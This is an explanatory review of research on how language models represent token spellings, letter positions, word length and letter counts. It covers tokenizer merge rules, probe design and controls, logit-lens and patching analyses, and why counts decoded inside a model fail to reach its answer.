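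Sato and Sasano attribute the drop to the lost link between form and meaning. But their substitution would also destroy explicit spellings, since the single letters in "t a b l e" are tokens too, and their random replacements are unrelated to the string that replaces "table". The drop from 66.7% to 53.8% therefore includes the loss of whatever the model had learned from spelled-out words, and the experiment does not show how large that loss was.

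In another version, they replaced each letter at random every time it occurred, so that "she" could become "xwe" in one place and "dmj" in another. This text contains no words, grammar or spellings, so they expected the probe to do no better than chance. The probe reached 58.2% accuracy. When they treated each string between spaces as one token instead of using a tokenizer, accuracy was 50.0%. The letter information therefore had to come from the way the tokenizer splits text.

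### How a tokenizer reveals letters

A byte-pair tokenizer has a ranked list of merge rules. To split a word, it starts from single characters and repeatedly applies the highest-ranked rule that fits, until none does. Sato and Sasano give the example of the string "abcd" after a space, where the split depends on whether the rule joining b and c ranks above the rule joining c and d.

| Step | b + c ranks higher | c + d ranks higher |
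|---|---|---|
| Start | ␣, a, b, c, d | ␣, a, b, c, d |
| Join the space to a | ␣a, b, c, d | ␣a, b, c, d |
| Apply the higher-ranked rule | ␣a, bc, d | ␣a, b, cd |
| Apply the next rule that fits | ␣a, bcd | ␣ab, cd |

If b + c ranks higher, the tokenizer never produces ␣ab followed by cd from this string, because b and c join before either can join another letter. More generally, tokens that end in b rarely come just before tokens that start with c, whatever their other letters are. Giving similar embeddings to tokens with the same unlikely neighbours helps the model predict the next token, so tokens ending in b come to have something in common that a probe can find. Sato and Sasano confirmed the pattern in the scrambled text, where pairs of letters with low-ranked merge rules met more often at the boundary between two tokens.

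To test this explanation, they built a tokenizer whose vocabulary contained every combination of one to three letters, with and without a space in front, and put its merge rules in random order. The model trained with this tokenizer reached 62.4% accuracy on scrambled text. Accuracy fell to 50.1% when they replaced each token in the tokenized text with a random one of the same length, which removes the traces of the merge rules but leaves everything else unchanged.

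The results by position also fit the explanation. For tokens at the start of a word, the probe detected the third letter, which touches the next token, 90.6% of the time. It did no better than chance (49.8%) on the first letter, which touches only the space.

These experiments refute the claim that models can learn about letters only from explicit spellings. The scrambled text could not spell out any token, yet the model still learned something about which letters its tokens contain. The experiments do not quite refute Long's stronger claim about spelling a token, because knowing that a token contains the letter b is much less than knowing all its letters in order. A direct test would be to remove every explicit spelling of certain tokens from otherwise normal text, train a model on that text, and ask it to spell those tokens.

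### Letter sequences, meaning and grammar

In normal English, one part of a word also gives clues to the letters that come next, because spelling rules out many sequences. For example, "ck" rarely begins a word, and "tch" usually follows a short vowel, as in "catch". To separate this effect from merge rules, Sato and Sasano trained a model on normal text with a tokenizer that cuts words into groups of three letters, so that "enterprise" becomes ent, erp, ris and e. The probe was right 80.3% of the time for tokens that follow another part of the same word, and 50.1% of the time for tokens at the start of a word.

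The gap of 30 points is the largest effect in the study, but the result at the start of words is puzzling. The letters in "ent" limit what can follow them, just as the letters before "erp" limit what can come next, so some information should have reached the first token as well. Short words such as "the" are also whole tokens under this scheme, and their meaning and grammar should have helped. With an ordinary byte-pair tokenizer and tokens of up to three letters, the probe reached 75.3% at the start of words and 86.2% inside them. Sato and Sasano attribute the improvement at the start to merge rules.

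Sato and Sasano studied meaning and grammar with whole words as tokens, which excludes both merge rules and effects between parts of a word. The probe's accuracy on normal text was 61.2%. Some groups of letters go with certain meanings, as in "slip", "slide" and "slope", so words that share them may have similar embeddings. To test whether the probe relied on this, Sato and Sasano split the words so that the letter in question never had the same neighbour in the training and test sets. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when they split words by the preceding letter and to 57.8% when they used the following one. The drop may overstate the role of meaning, because the split also keeps related forms such as "slide" and "sliding" in the same set.

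Removing grammatical endings from the training text had an effect of similar size. Accuracy was 58.2% without endings such as the plural -s and the past tense -ed, and 57.3% without endings such as -ly and -ful as well. Grammar thus contributes three or four percentage points, in line with Kaushal and Mahowald's finding that it explains only part of what models learn.

Sato and Sasano acknowledge that their normal web text may have contained word lists and spelling rules, so the 66.7% could partly reflect explicit spelling information. They also studied only English and small models. On the same length-matched test, GPT-2 reached 75.5% and GPT-J 84.0%, and it is unclear which clues give larger models the additional information.

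### From letters to counts

These probes test whether a token contains a letter, not how many times, so even a perfect score would not be enough for counting. A probe for r should give a positive result for both "bury", which has one r, and "berry", which has two. The merge-rule patterns also mostly indicate the letters at the edges of a token. Later layers can add to the information in the embedding, but the model must still turn the letters into a number.

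Itzhak and Levy tested whether giving a model spelling information before training would help it predict text. They trained a set of embeddings until a probe could spell 93.5% of held-out tokens from them, then trained RoBERTa-Large starting from those embeddings. After 1,000 training steps, the model predicted text no better than one that had started from random embeddings. Itzhak and Levy concluded that models may quickly learn as much spelling as they need from ordinary text.

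*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* reports a different result with a different method, which adds to each token's embedding a second list of numbers computed from the token's first 16 bytes (for English, its first 16 letters) and their positions. The letters remain part of the input throughout, whereas training could overwrite the spellings that Itzhak and Levy's models started with. Models with these embeddings predicted text as well as ordinary models trained with about 8% more computation, so knowledge of spelling seems to help with language in general.

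Including the spelling of every token in the input helped less with counting. In the largest models tested, which had about 800 million parameters, it raised accuracy at counting a given letter from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither model reversed any word correctly, and both usually wrote the word forwards instead. Larger models might make better use of the spelling.

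## What probes find at the word and at the answer

Spelling information in a token embedding has to pass through dozens of layers before it can affect an answer. Researchers can track it along the way by training probes on the hidden states at any token and layer. The results depend heavily on the design of the probe and the choice of test words.

### How a probe learns

To train a probe for last letters, a researcher runs a language model on several thousand words and saves the hidden state at each word from one layer, such as the tenth. The researcher labels each saved state with the word's last letter, such as y for "strawberry" and d for "orchard", then fits a small classifier to most of the labeled states and tests it on the rest, without changing the language model.

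The simplest classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight and adds up the results, once for each letter k:

score(k) = wₖ · h + bₖ.

The probe predicts the letter with the highest score, and training adjusts the weights w and the constants b. A nonlinear probe has extra layers between the hidden state and the scores. These let it find information stored in more complicated ways, but it can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to a camera, which doesn't recognise objects just because a neural network can classify its photographs.

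The hidden state at a word usually identifies the word, so a large enough probe can memorise the answer for each training word. Acharya and colleagues saw this in an early test with about 100 words. When the same words could appear in training and testing, a probe predicted a word's most frequent letter from the hidden states of the model Qwen3-8B with 100% accuracy, because it had memorised the answers. On new words its accuracy was 35.8%, barely above the 30.9% it would get by always giving the most common answer. The probe had only about 26 training words, which probably explains the low accuracy. With a pool of 6,000 words, accuracy on new words rose to 84.5%.

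### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech, from 45 options, out of the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and trained the same kind of probe on those. ELMo cannot have learned labels that someone drew at random afterwards, so a probe can only get them right by memorising. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

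selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels.

A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 internal units was about as accurate on the real labels (97.3%) but got 92.8% of the random ones right, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Reducing it to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word easier to recognise, which helps the probe guess its part of speech.

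Selectivity is still a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make an unnatural comparison, since the best strategy is to memorise every known word and guess the most common label for the rest. The check is also of limited use for letters. If no test word occurs in training, memorising words cannot help, so any probe will do no better than chance on random labels. Datta and colleagues left out random-label control tasks for this reason. Acharya and colleagues did not run them either, but do not rely on this argument.

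Test words can contain tokens that the probe saw in training, even when the words themselves were held out. If "blueberry" is in the training set and "strawberry" is in the test set, and both end in the token "berry", the probe has already learned that this token goes with y. It can then give the right last letter for "strawberry" without any information about spelling. A control that assigned a random label to each final token would show how much a probe gains this way.

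### The word-only floor

New words can also contain clues unrelated to what the probe is meant to read, such as word length in a counting task. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) gives an example from arithmetic. When a number is written in base 8, its remainder after division by 16 depends only on the last two digits. Classifiers read this remainder perfectly from a trained network, but also from an untrained network and from the digits themselves.

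Acharya and colleagues therefore compare each probe with a word-only floor, which is the accuracy of the best of several simple predictors that don't use the model's hidden states. One predictor uses the word's length, another uses the set of letters in the word without their order or how often each appears, and others combine these or add the letter the question asks about. The researchers leave out predictors that would give the answer away, such as length when the task is to name the length.

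The floor can be much higher than the accuracy of a simple guess. Always guessing the most common last letter is right 14.5% of the time, but predicting the last letter from a word's length and set of letters is right 55.2% of the time. For instance, a word that contains a y often ends in it. A probe with 50% accuracy would therefore be below the floor, even though it would do much better than the simple guess.

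But a probe that only matches the floor may still have found something about letters. The floor's predictors receive the word's true letters, which the language model never does. If a hidden state encodes which letters a word contains, as Kaushal and Mahowald found for embeddings, the model has learned something about spelling, yet a probe might still not beat the floor. Comparing a probe with the floor tests whether the hidden state contains anything beyond the word's length and a list of its letters, such as the order of the letters, which spelling requires, or how many times each occurs, which counting requires.

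### How later layers add letters

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Tatsuya Hiraoka and Kentaro Inui followed the spelling of single tokens through four models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used lowercase tokens that can begin a word and have at least five letters, including fragments such as "immedi". For each of the first five letters, they trained a nonlinear probe on 90% of the tokens and tested it on the other 10%.

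The probe identified the first letter from the embedding with more than 80% accuracy in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy fell with each later letter, and in Amber-6.7B it was much lower even for the first. The models did better than the probe when asked to spell the tokens. All four got each of the first five letters right more than 70% of the time, and the gap between model and probe widened with each letter.

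Hiraoka and Inui then probed the layers. When a model spelling "token" has written "t o", the next letter should be k, so they trained the probe for the third letter on the hidden state at the o. In most of the models, probe accuracy was fair in the early layers, fell in the middle layers, and then rose sharply at what they call the breakthrough layer, which in LLaMA3-8B is about 45% of the way through the network. By the last layers, the probes were about as accurate as the models' own spelling. In three of the four models, the breakthrough layer was also the layer whose attention drew most heavily on the hidden state at the original token.

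Hiraoka and Inui conclude that embeddings hold little beyond the first letter and that the middle and later layers rebuild the rest. But the comparison favours the later layers. The embedding probe has only the token, while the hidden state at the o can also draw on the letters already written, and English spelling limits what may follow them. Hiraoka and Inui give no baseline for how well the earlier letters alone would predict the next one. Near the end of the network, the model is about to produce the letter, so the probe partly reads the model's answer. Neither point explains the sudden rise in the middle layers, since the letters already written are available from the first layer. Together with the attention result, the rise suggests that the model retrieves letters from the token at about that depth.

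### The same property at two places

If a probe at the answer position can recover the last letter of "orchard", the model may already store that letter with the word, or it may have worked it out in response to the question. Acharya and colleagues separated these possibilities by probing at both the word and the answer. They tested 16 open models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on eleven tasks with common English words of three to nine letters.

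The first place is the word itself, in the neutral sentence *The word "cat" appears in this sentence.* A language model reads from left to right, so the hidden states at "cat" depend only on that word and the two words and quotation mark before it. The model has therefore encoded anything a probe finds there without being prompted for it. The second place is the answer position, at the end of a prompt such as *The last letter of the word "cat" is*. For comparison, they also probed the end of the neutral sentence. All the probes were linear, and no word occurred in both training and testing.

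The table shows averages over the 16 models for prompts that began with three other sentences of the same kind. For the question, these were three solved examples. All columns after the floor are in percentage points above the floor.

| Property | Word-only floor | At the word | End of the sentence without a question | Answer position after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 47.5% | +49.2 | +39.6 | +52.2 |
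| Last letter | 55.2% | +29.6 | −0.4 | +39.3 |
| Most frequent letter | 40.0% | +16.2 | +1.8 | +35.7 |
| Word length | 35.1% | +1.9 | +6.2 | +38.3 |

In every model, probes could read a word's first, last and most frequent letters at the word itself. The token embedding already held about 70% of this information, with 69% to 73% for the last letter, 75% to 82% for the most frequent letter and 53% to 56% for the first. Larger models did not reliably store more of this information. These results fit the evidence that models learn much of a token's spelling from ordinary text and store it with the token.

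Probes could read the last letter at the word, but no longer at the end of the sentence if the prompt hadn't asked for it. Asking for the letter made it readable at the answer position, and this effect grew with model size. In prompts without examples, each tenfold increase in parameters added 12.6 points to the difference between asking and not asking for the last letter, and 19.2 points for the most frequent letter. The effect also grew with model size when the question asked for the letter in a given position or the letter before another one. The growth came entirely from later layers. In the first quarter of the network, the effect was about the same in small and large models.

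In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the last letter was less readable at the answer position than at the word (25.7 points above the floor compared with 30.7), but in the 14-billion-parameter phi-4 it was more readable (43.4 compared with 34.4). Larger models therefore seem to do more than copy what a linear probe can find at the word. They may combine information from several tokens, compute something new, or convert existing information into a form that a linear probe can read more easily. Acharya and colleagues say their measurements cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

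The probe must be picking up more than the answer that the model is about to give. Larger models are right more often, so a signal that came only from their answers would also grow with size. But the signal still grows when the prompt contains no examples, even though larger models then tend to continue the sentence instead of answering.

To test how specific the effect was, Acharya and colleagues probed for one property while the prompt asked about another, such as the last letter when the question was about length. About 70% of the effect on the last letter appeared only when the question was about the last letter. For the most frequent letter, the share was 40%, and 38% came from asking any question about the word's letters.

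### Word length

Length behaves differently from the letter properties. In prompts without examples, probes for length scored only 0.3 points above the floor at the word's last token and 19.3 points above it at the answer position. With three examples, they scored 1.9 and 38.3 points above it. Acharya and colleagues conclude that models assemble the length at the answer position instead of storing it with the word.

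There is some information about length at the word. With three examples, the probe there predicted the length correctly 37% of the time, twice the 18.5% it would get by always guessing the most common length. But the set of letters in a word predicts its length almost as well, because longer words contain more different letters.

The way a tokenizer splits words may explain part of the result. If a model stored the length of each token, it would store 3, 2 and 5 for strawberry, split into str, aw and berry. A probe at the last token would find only the 5, unless an earlier layer had added up the lengths. Acharya and colleagues also tried averaging the hidden states over all of a word's tokens, but the average length here is 3.3, and a probe would also need the number of tokens to recover the total of ten. Analysing single-token words separately would test this explanation, but their study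 did not do so. If a probe could read length at the word for those, the step missing for words with several tokens would be adding the token lengths.

Asking the question before the word appears may also help. In a follow-up test, the length was 8.9 points more readable at the word when the question came first than when it came afterwards, and this held for all 16 models. However, changing the text before the word from "The word" to "In the word", with no question yet asked, made a difference of 6.3 points. The gain may have come from the change in wording rather than the question.

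### Shortcuts in counting

The first version of the counting task asked how often a given letter occurs in a word, with equal numbers of examples for each count. Probes at the answer position beat the word-only floor in only 2 of the 16 models. The floor was high, at 67.6%, because Acharya and colleagues had unintentionally chosen words that made the answer easy to predict.

One shortcut was word length. Longer words tended to have higher counts because they have more room for a letter to repeat, as in "sentence", which has three e's. Length alone predicted the count 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always guessing the most common answer. Acharya and colleagues then balanced the lengths, so that every count was equally common among words of each length. The floor fell only to 61.1%, because two other shortcuts remained.

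A probe could use two cues to predict the count. One was the letter in the question. About half of the questions with the answer three were about e, as in "eleven" and "between", so a probe could do well by answering "three" whenever the question was about e. The other was the number of repeated letters in the word (its length minus its number of different letters). In "planet" this number is zero, so every letter in the word must occur exactly once. A probe that could identify such words could answer "one" without using the letter in the question. The number of repeated letters alone predicted the count 59.4% of the time.

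The final version used only words in which two letters repeat earlier ones, with questions about letters that occur once, twice and three times in words of the same length. "Appear", "letter" and "eleven" would fit, because each has six letters, four of them distinct, and they contain one, two and three e's. A probe can no longer get the number of e's from the length, the number of repeats or the fact that the question is about e. The floor fell to 40.4%, and the probes beat it in 14 of the 16 models with three examples and in all 16 without examples.

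The probes did better because the words changed, since the models were the same. The first set of words was too predictable for a probe to show what most models had encoded about counts, so the results could have suggested that those models had no usable information. The information is still far from complete. The best result was about 66%, which is 25.9 points above the floor, and guessing would be right a third of the time. Counts also did not follow the pattern of last letters. About half of the signal remained when the prompt named the letter but did not ask a question, and the effect of the question did not clearly grow with model size.

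### How much is in the embedding

The two studies seem to disagree about what embeddings encode. Hiraoka and Inui found that embeddings encode the first letter and progressively less about the others. Acharya and colleagues found that embeddings hold most of what models store about the last letter. Converted back to plain accuracy, their figures mean a linear probe on the embedding gets the first letter right about 73% of the time and the last about 78%.

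Much of the difference may come from the tokens. Hiraoka and Inui used single tokens of at least five letters and never probed specifically for the last letter. Acharya and colleagues used whole words, many of which probably end in a short, common token. If a tokenizer splits "talking" and "walking" into "talk", "walk" and a shared "ing", a probe trained on one word can predict the last letter of the other from "ing" alone. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of their last-letter result, and that splitting the data by token would settle the question. Hiraoka and Inui did split by token, but at random, so "liberty" could be in the training set while "libert" was in the test set. Removing such closely related tokens nearly halved accuracy in Itzhak and Levy's spelling test. The embeddings may therefore hold less general spelling information than either study suggests.

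The type of probe makes the disagreement harder to explain. Hiraoka and Inui used nonlinear probes because linear ones could not read letters from the embeddings they tested, whereas Acharya and colleagues succeeded with only linear probes. MW and JB also succeeded with linear probes in their LessWrong post *linear encoding of character level information in gpt j*, identifying the first letter of GPT-J's tokens with about 98.7% accuracy. That figure may be too high because they scored the probes on the whole vocabulary, not just on held-out tokens. Still, Hiraoka and Inui's failure with linear probes is unlikely to hold for embeddings in general. It could be due to their models, their longer tokens or the way they trained the linear probe. Running both kinds of probe on the same models and the same split of tokens would show which of these is responsible.

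### Reading and using

A probe can read information that the model does not use. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared how well probes read sentence structure from language models with how well the same models did on grammar tests. Probe accuracy did not explain the models' performance.

A probe may also do a calculation that the model has not done. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested this with ten copies of the same question that differed in a single digit. An ordinary probe at the end of the prompt read the digit only 12% to 27% of the time. A probe that compared the ten copies read it 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models. Even an irrelevant number or the name of a colour left a trace at the end of the prompt. A probe that seems to read a result may therefore be reading the numbers that go into it. This matters for word length because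 a linear probe can add. If the lengths of the separate tokens all reached the answer position, the probe could add them up even if the model never did.

Failure to read an answer from a model's hidden states is also weak evidence that the answer is absent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment in which changes to hidden states steered a model's output in 5 of 72 cases where three methods had all failed to read the answer.

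To test what LLaMA3-8B uses to spell, Hiraoka and Inui switched off the 100 most influential neurons (single units inside the layers) for each letter position. The model's spelling worsened only a little for the first two letters and more from the third onwards. The model evidently relies on these neurons, but the experiment does not show what information they carry.

MW and JB changed the information that their probes read. A linear probe's weights define a direction in embedding space, and the further a token's embedding points in the direction for p, the more likely the token is to start with p. They removed the component along this direction from the embedding of "peace", did the same for the first letters of about 1,000 other tokens, and asked GPT-J for the first letter of each. Its accuracy fell from 96.7% to about 94.5%, so it could evidently answer without the component that the probe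 relied on. When they reversed the component instead, GPT-J got 25.2% of the tokens wrong, and in 91% of those cases it named another letter of the same token. The direction therefore has some effect on the answer. This would show that GPT-J has a usable representation of the first letter only if the same change also affected other tasks, such as spelling the whole word.

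## Why a count inside the model may not reach the answer

In letter counting, a probe often reads the right number from a model's hidden states while the model gives a wrong one. The model may not carry the count from the word to the answer position, or the count may arrive in a form that the output head does not use. The count may also affect the output head's scores without giving the right number the highest score. Researchers use two methods to find out where the failure occurs.

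### Following a count from layer to layer

The output head has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token t, it multiplies each number in the final hidden state h by the matching weight in that token's row and adds up the results:

score(t) = uₜ · h.

Given the prompt "The number of p's in apple is", a model that counts correctly gives "2" a higher score, or logit, than "1" or "3" at the last token, "is". The logit lens computes these scores at earlier layers. Researchers take the hidden state at "is" after, say, the tenth layer, rescale it as the model rescales its final hidden state, and apply the output head. Repeating this at every layer shows how the prediction changes through the model. If "2" scores highest after layer 25 but "1" scores highest at the end, the layers after 25 changed the prediction.

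The logit lens involves no training, so it cannot learn to do the counting itself, as a probe might. But it detects only what the output head would detect, so it can miss a count that a probe reads perfectly. A poor prediction from a middle layer therefore does not mean that the count is absent.

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects a model's answer. Researchers run "The number of p's in apple is" and save the hidden states. Then they run "The number of a's in apple is", replace one hidden state with the saved state from the same place in the first run, and let the later layers run. If the model now favors "2" over "1", the copied state carries something that affects the answer.

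To measure the effect, Datta and colleagues take the score of the first prompt's right answer and subtract the average score of the two strongest wrong answers. Call this lead Δ. The share of the lead that a patch restores is

(Δ_patched − Δ_second) / (Δ_first − Δ_second).

If the lead is 3 in the first run, −1 in the second and 1 after patching, the patch restores (1 + 1) / (3 + 1), or half, of the lost lead. A value of zero means the copied state made no difference, and a negative value means it moved the model further from the right answer.

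### Fixed answers and late layers

Datta and colleagues tested twelve models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests. On 10,000 prompts whose correct answers were split evenly among one, two and three, accuracy stayed near the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the LLaMA models spread their answers about evenly whatever the word was. Both patterns are right a third of the time on a balanced test. Most instruction-tuned models instead switched between "1" and "2" and reached around 40%. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

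In Qwen2.5-3B, probes recovered the count of a letter within individual tokens with over 90% accuracy in the early layers. Accuracy was still above 80% at the word's last token, where the count has to cover the whole word, but it was below 80% in every layer at the end of the prompt. Probes could also recover the right count on prompts that the model got wrong. Some information therefore seems to be lost between the word and the end of the prompt, but too little to explain why the model's answers are no better than guesses.

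Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks with random labels, since keeping the test words out of the probe's training set already stops it from memorising their answers. But test words can still share clues with training words, such as the same final token or length. Acharya and colleagues' word-only floor for counting was 67.6% before they removed such clues, so such a floor would be a more useful control than random labels.

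The comparison between 80% and 33% also favors the probes, because their task was easier. The models had to choose between one, two and three. For each letter, the probe's data had 1,000 words without that letter and 1,000 for each higher count, until such words ran out. Few words contain two q's, so the probe for q probably only had to distinguish zero from one, where a guess is right half the time. Each probe also dealt with a single letter, whereas the models had to work out from the prompt which letter to count.

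Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to look for where wrong answers take over. They tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the right answer, averaged over about 100 prompts. The final layer raised the probability of the habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and 7% in LLaMA-3.2-3B. They also separated each layer into its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP, which processes each token separately. In Qwen, the second-to-last layer's MLP took about 4% of the probability away from the right answer, the final layer's attention heads took 9%, and its MLP took 8%. In LLaMA, the final MLP accounted for nearly all the effect, at about 7.5%. They conclude that late layers suppress a correct count.

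That conclusion goes further than the measurements support. The averages include only prompts that the model answered wrongly, so the gap must be positive at the end. It usually starts near zero, because the logit lens gives little probability to any digit in early layers. The gap therefore has to rise, and the new finding is that so much of the rise comes in the last two layers. The gap can also widen while the right answer becomes more likely, if the wrong answer gains more probability. A model that always answers "1" presumably also raises the score of "1" for words with one p, where it is correct. A late preference for "1" would fit the data as well as a mechanism that suppresses correct counts. Running the same analysis on prompts that the model gets right would help distinguish these two explanations.

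Patching gave weaker results. No single attention layer clearly carried information from the word to the answer, and the effects were mostly under 5% and scattered over many layers. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B had a negative effect of 10% to 15%, which fits with suppression. But the method requires prompt pairs in which the model already leans towards the right answer on the first prompt. The patching results therefore come from fairly successful runs, while the logit lens results come from failures, and the two may not involve the same mechanism.

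### Counts at right angles to the digits

Garcia proposes a geometric explanation. Most of the experiments ask Qwen3-8B how many things of one kind a passage mentions, for example "How many cats are in the passage?" This is easier than counting letters because each cat appears in the prompt as text. Linear probes could predict the number, explaining over 99% of its variation. But even when limited to the digits 1 to 9, the model chose the right one only 13.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for random guessing.

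If a hidden state moves a distance s along the direction c given by the count probe's weights, the score of token t changes by

s × |uₜ| × cos θ,

where |uₜ| is the length of the token's row in the output head and θ is the angle between the row and c. At a right angle the cosine is zero, and the score does not change however far the state moves. Garcia measured the cosines between the count direction and the rows for number tokens. Ignoring signs, their average was at most 0.032 in every layer, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. On this account, the model has the count but stores it where the digits' scores cannot reflect it.

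Almost any two directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles, though. Hidden states in Qwen3-8B have 4,096 numbers. To find the typical cosine between two random directions, let one of them be the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other direction, taken as a vector of length one. Its 4,096 squared coordinates add up to one, and by symmetry each has the same average, 1/4,096. A typical cosine is the square root of that:

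1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

The average over all layers in Garcia's measurements was also 0.016, and the highest layer was only twice the typical value. A direction unrelated to counting would give much the same values.

Garcia answers that a large space does not prevent alignment. A probe for the token the model was about to produce had an average cosine of 0.115 with the output head, compared with 0.035 for the count probe in the same test. This is a good control, and it suggests that the output head is not tuned to the count direction. But other results in the paper weaken the link between the angle and the failure. The count direction was just as close to a right angle with the output head (average cosine 0.015) on varied everyday prompts, such as "In the park, I saw …", where Qwen3-8B counted correctly 88.7% of the time.

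A probe's direction may also differ from the direction in which hidden states move as the count changes, because a probe adjusts its weights to cancel out unrelated variation. The difference between average hidden states for different counts measures that movement more directly. Garcia used this measure for the last few layers and found a cosine of 0.038, which is still small but about three times the 0.013 for random directions. If hidden states move far enough, even a small cosine can change which digit scores highest.

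### Retraining the output head or the attention layers

Garcia also tried to repair the model. One method retrains only the nine rows of the output head that score the digits 1 to 9, or 36,864 weights out of billions. Accuracy on counting things in a passage rose from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model could choose only among the nine digits, but it was 0% in free generation, where the model may produce any token. In a follow-up test, the repaired model wrote no digit within its first eight tokens. It began with other text, and retraining the digit rows doesn't help when another token has the highest score.

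The success among nine digits is limited evidence about the original output head. Nine retrained rows on top of unchanged hidden states are a linear classifier trained on examples with known counts, which makes them a probe. They can use the same clues as any other probe, so their accuracy confirms that the final hidden state contains information about the count, but not that the original model used it. Garcia attributes the limit of about 60% to the difficulty of the task, but a separate linear classifier read the digit from final hidden states with 100% accuracy, so the limit may have more to do with the training method or the choice of prompts.

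The other repair used LoRA on the attention layers, with 7.67 million added weights. It reached 83.1% in free generation, averaged over five runs trained on a mix of counting things, counting letters and addition. Three runs trained only on counting things reached 94.5% to 97.0%. At the last layer, the right digit's median rank among all 151,936 tokens rose from about 56,000th to first. Since the early layers still represented the count the same way, Garcia concludes that the training improved the route from the count to the output.

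Besides improving that route in the attention layers, training can raise accuracy by changing the MLPs. In a comparison with one run per version, LoRA on the MLPs got 96.0% right in free generation, against 63.5% for LoRA on the attention layers. With the MLP version, the logit lens still ranked the right digit around 3,400th at the end of the prompt. A model can evidently learn to give correct counts without making them readable to the output head at that point.

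Retraining nine rows raised letter-counting accuracy in choosing among the nine digits from 49.3% to 98.0%, while LoRA reached only 51.2% in free generation. If the 98.0% does not come from shortcuts such as word length, the letter count was available at the answer position before any training.

### Similar errors with different causes

Even models that make the same mistake may need different fixes. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on counting the items in a bracketed list. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one, such as 12 for a list of 11, while Llama-3.1-70B usually answered too low. When a model answered incorrectly, a probe at the answer position still recovered the true number 85% to 96% of the time, compared with 7% for a probe trained on shuffled counts.

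Ait Hou and colleagues then reversed and halved the output of one late MLP. This corrected 20% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors on odd lists but only 5.5% of Gemma's. Across all lists, it fixed 84 of Qwen's answers and spoiled 182. If a late layer only overwrote a finished count, weakening that layer should have fixed more answers than it spoiled. Asking the models to list the items before giving a number worked far better, raising the accuracy of Qwen, Gemma and a third model, OLMo-2-32B, to between 97% and 100%.

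A probe trained on lists of three to ten items predicted about ten for every longer list and got none of them right. The signal it used could distinguish familiar numbers but was not a general count that continues past ten.

### Information in the scores

A wrong answer does not mean that the output head has lost the count. An answer reports only which token had the highest score, and the other scores may still reveal the right number. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, prove this with a small counterexample, which translates easily to letters. Suppose that every word has either one or two p's, that the final hidden state contains the true count, and that the output head produces these scores:

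| True count | Score of "1" | Score of "2" | Answer | Score of "2" after adding 1.5 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Two | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The model always answers "1", even though the count is preserved in its output scores. The score of "2" reveals the count perfectly, and adding 1.5 to that score makes every answer correct. A probe of the hidden state also gives the right count on every error, but this doesn't show that the output head loses the information.

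In general, if Z is the true count, R the final hidden state, S the scores of the possible answers and A the answer itself, then

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | A),

where H is the uncertainty about the count that remains once the other quantity is known. Each step is computed from the one before, so it cannot add information. Comparing a probe with the model's answers measures the whole distance from R to A. To show that the output head loses the count, researchers must compare R with S, by training one classifier on hidden states and another on the scores.

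Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison with Pythia-1.4B on a memory task, in which it had to recall which of six tasks belonged to a given name. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, the classifier using hidden states was right 14.0% of the time and the one using scores 18.1%, so they detected no advantage for the hidden states. Both classifiers were weak, with only 20 training examples per possible answer, so the test could have missed a real difference.

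Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) provide stronger evidence in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked Qwen3-0.6B to answer YES or NO to whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from stated premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, an internal probe ranked the valid one higher 96% of the time. The model's score for YES minus its score for NO was higher for the valid conclusion 89% of the time, but YES scored higher than NO for every conclusion. Subtracting a fixed number, chosen using other types of argument, from this difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Including four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mostly by removing the preference for YES.

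Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to distinguish three conditions. If the scores rank the answers well but the model answers badly, its preferences are miscalibrated. If only a probe does well, the model has the information but its output doesn't show it. If neither does well, the information is probably absent. It was nearly absent when they asked the 0.6B model where an ant would be after four to six moves on a grid. In their logic task, the probe's advantage over the scores shrank from 7.6 percentage points in the 0.6B model to 0.8 in an 8B model.

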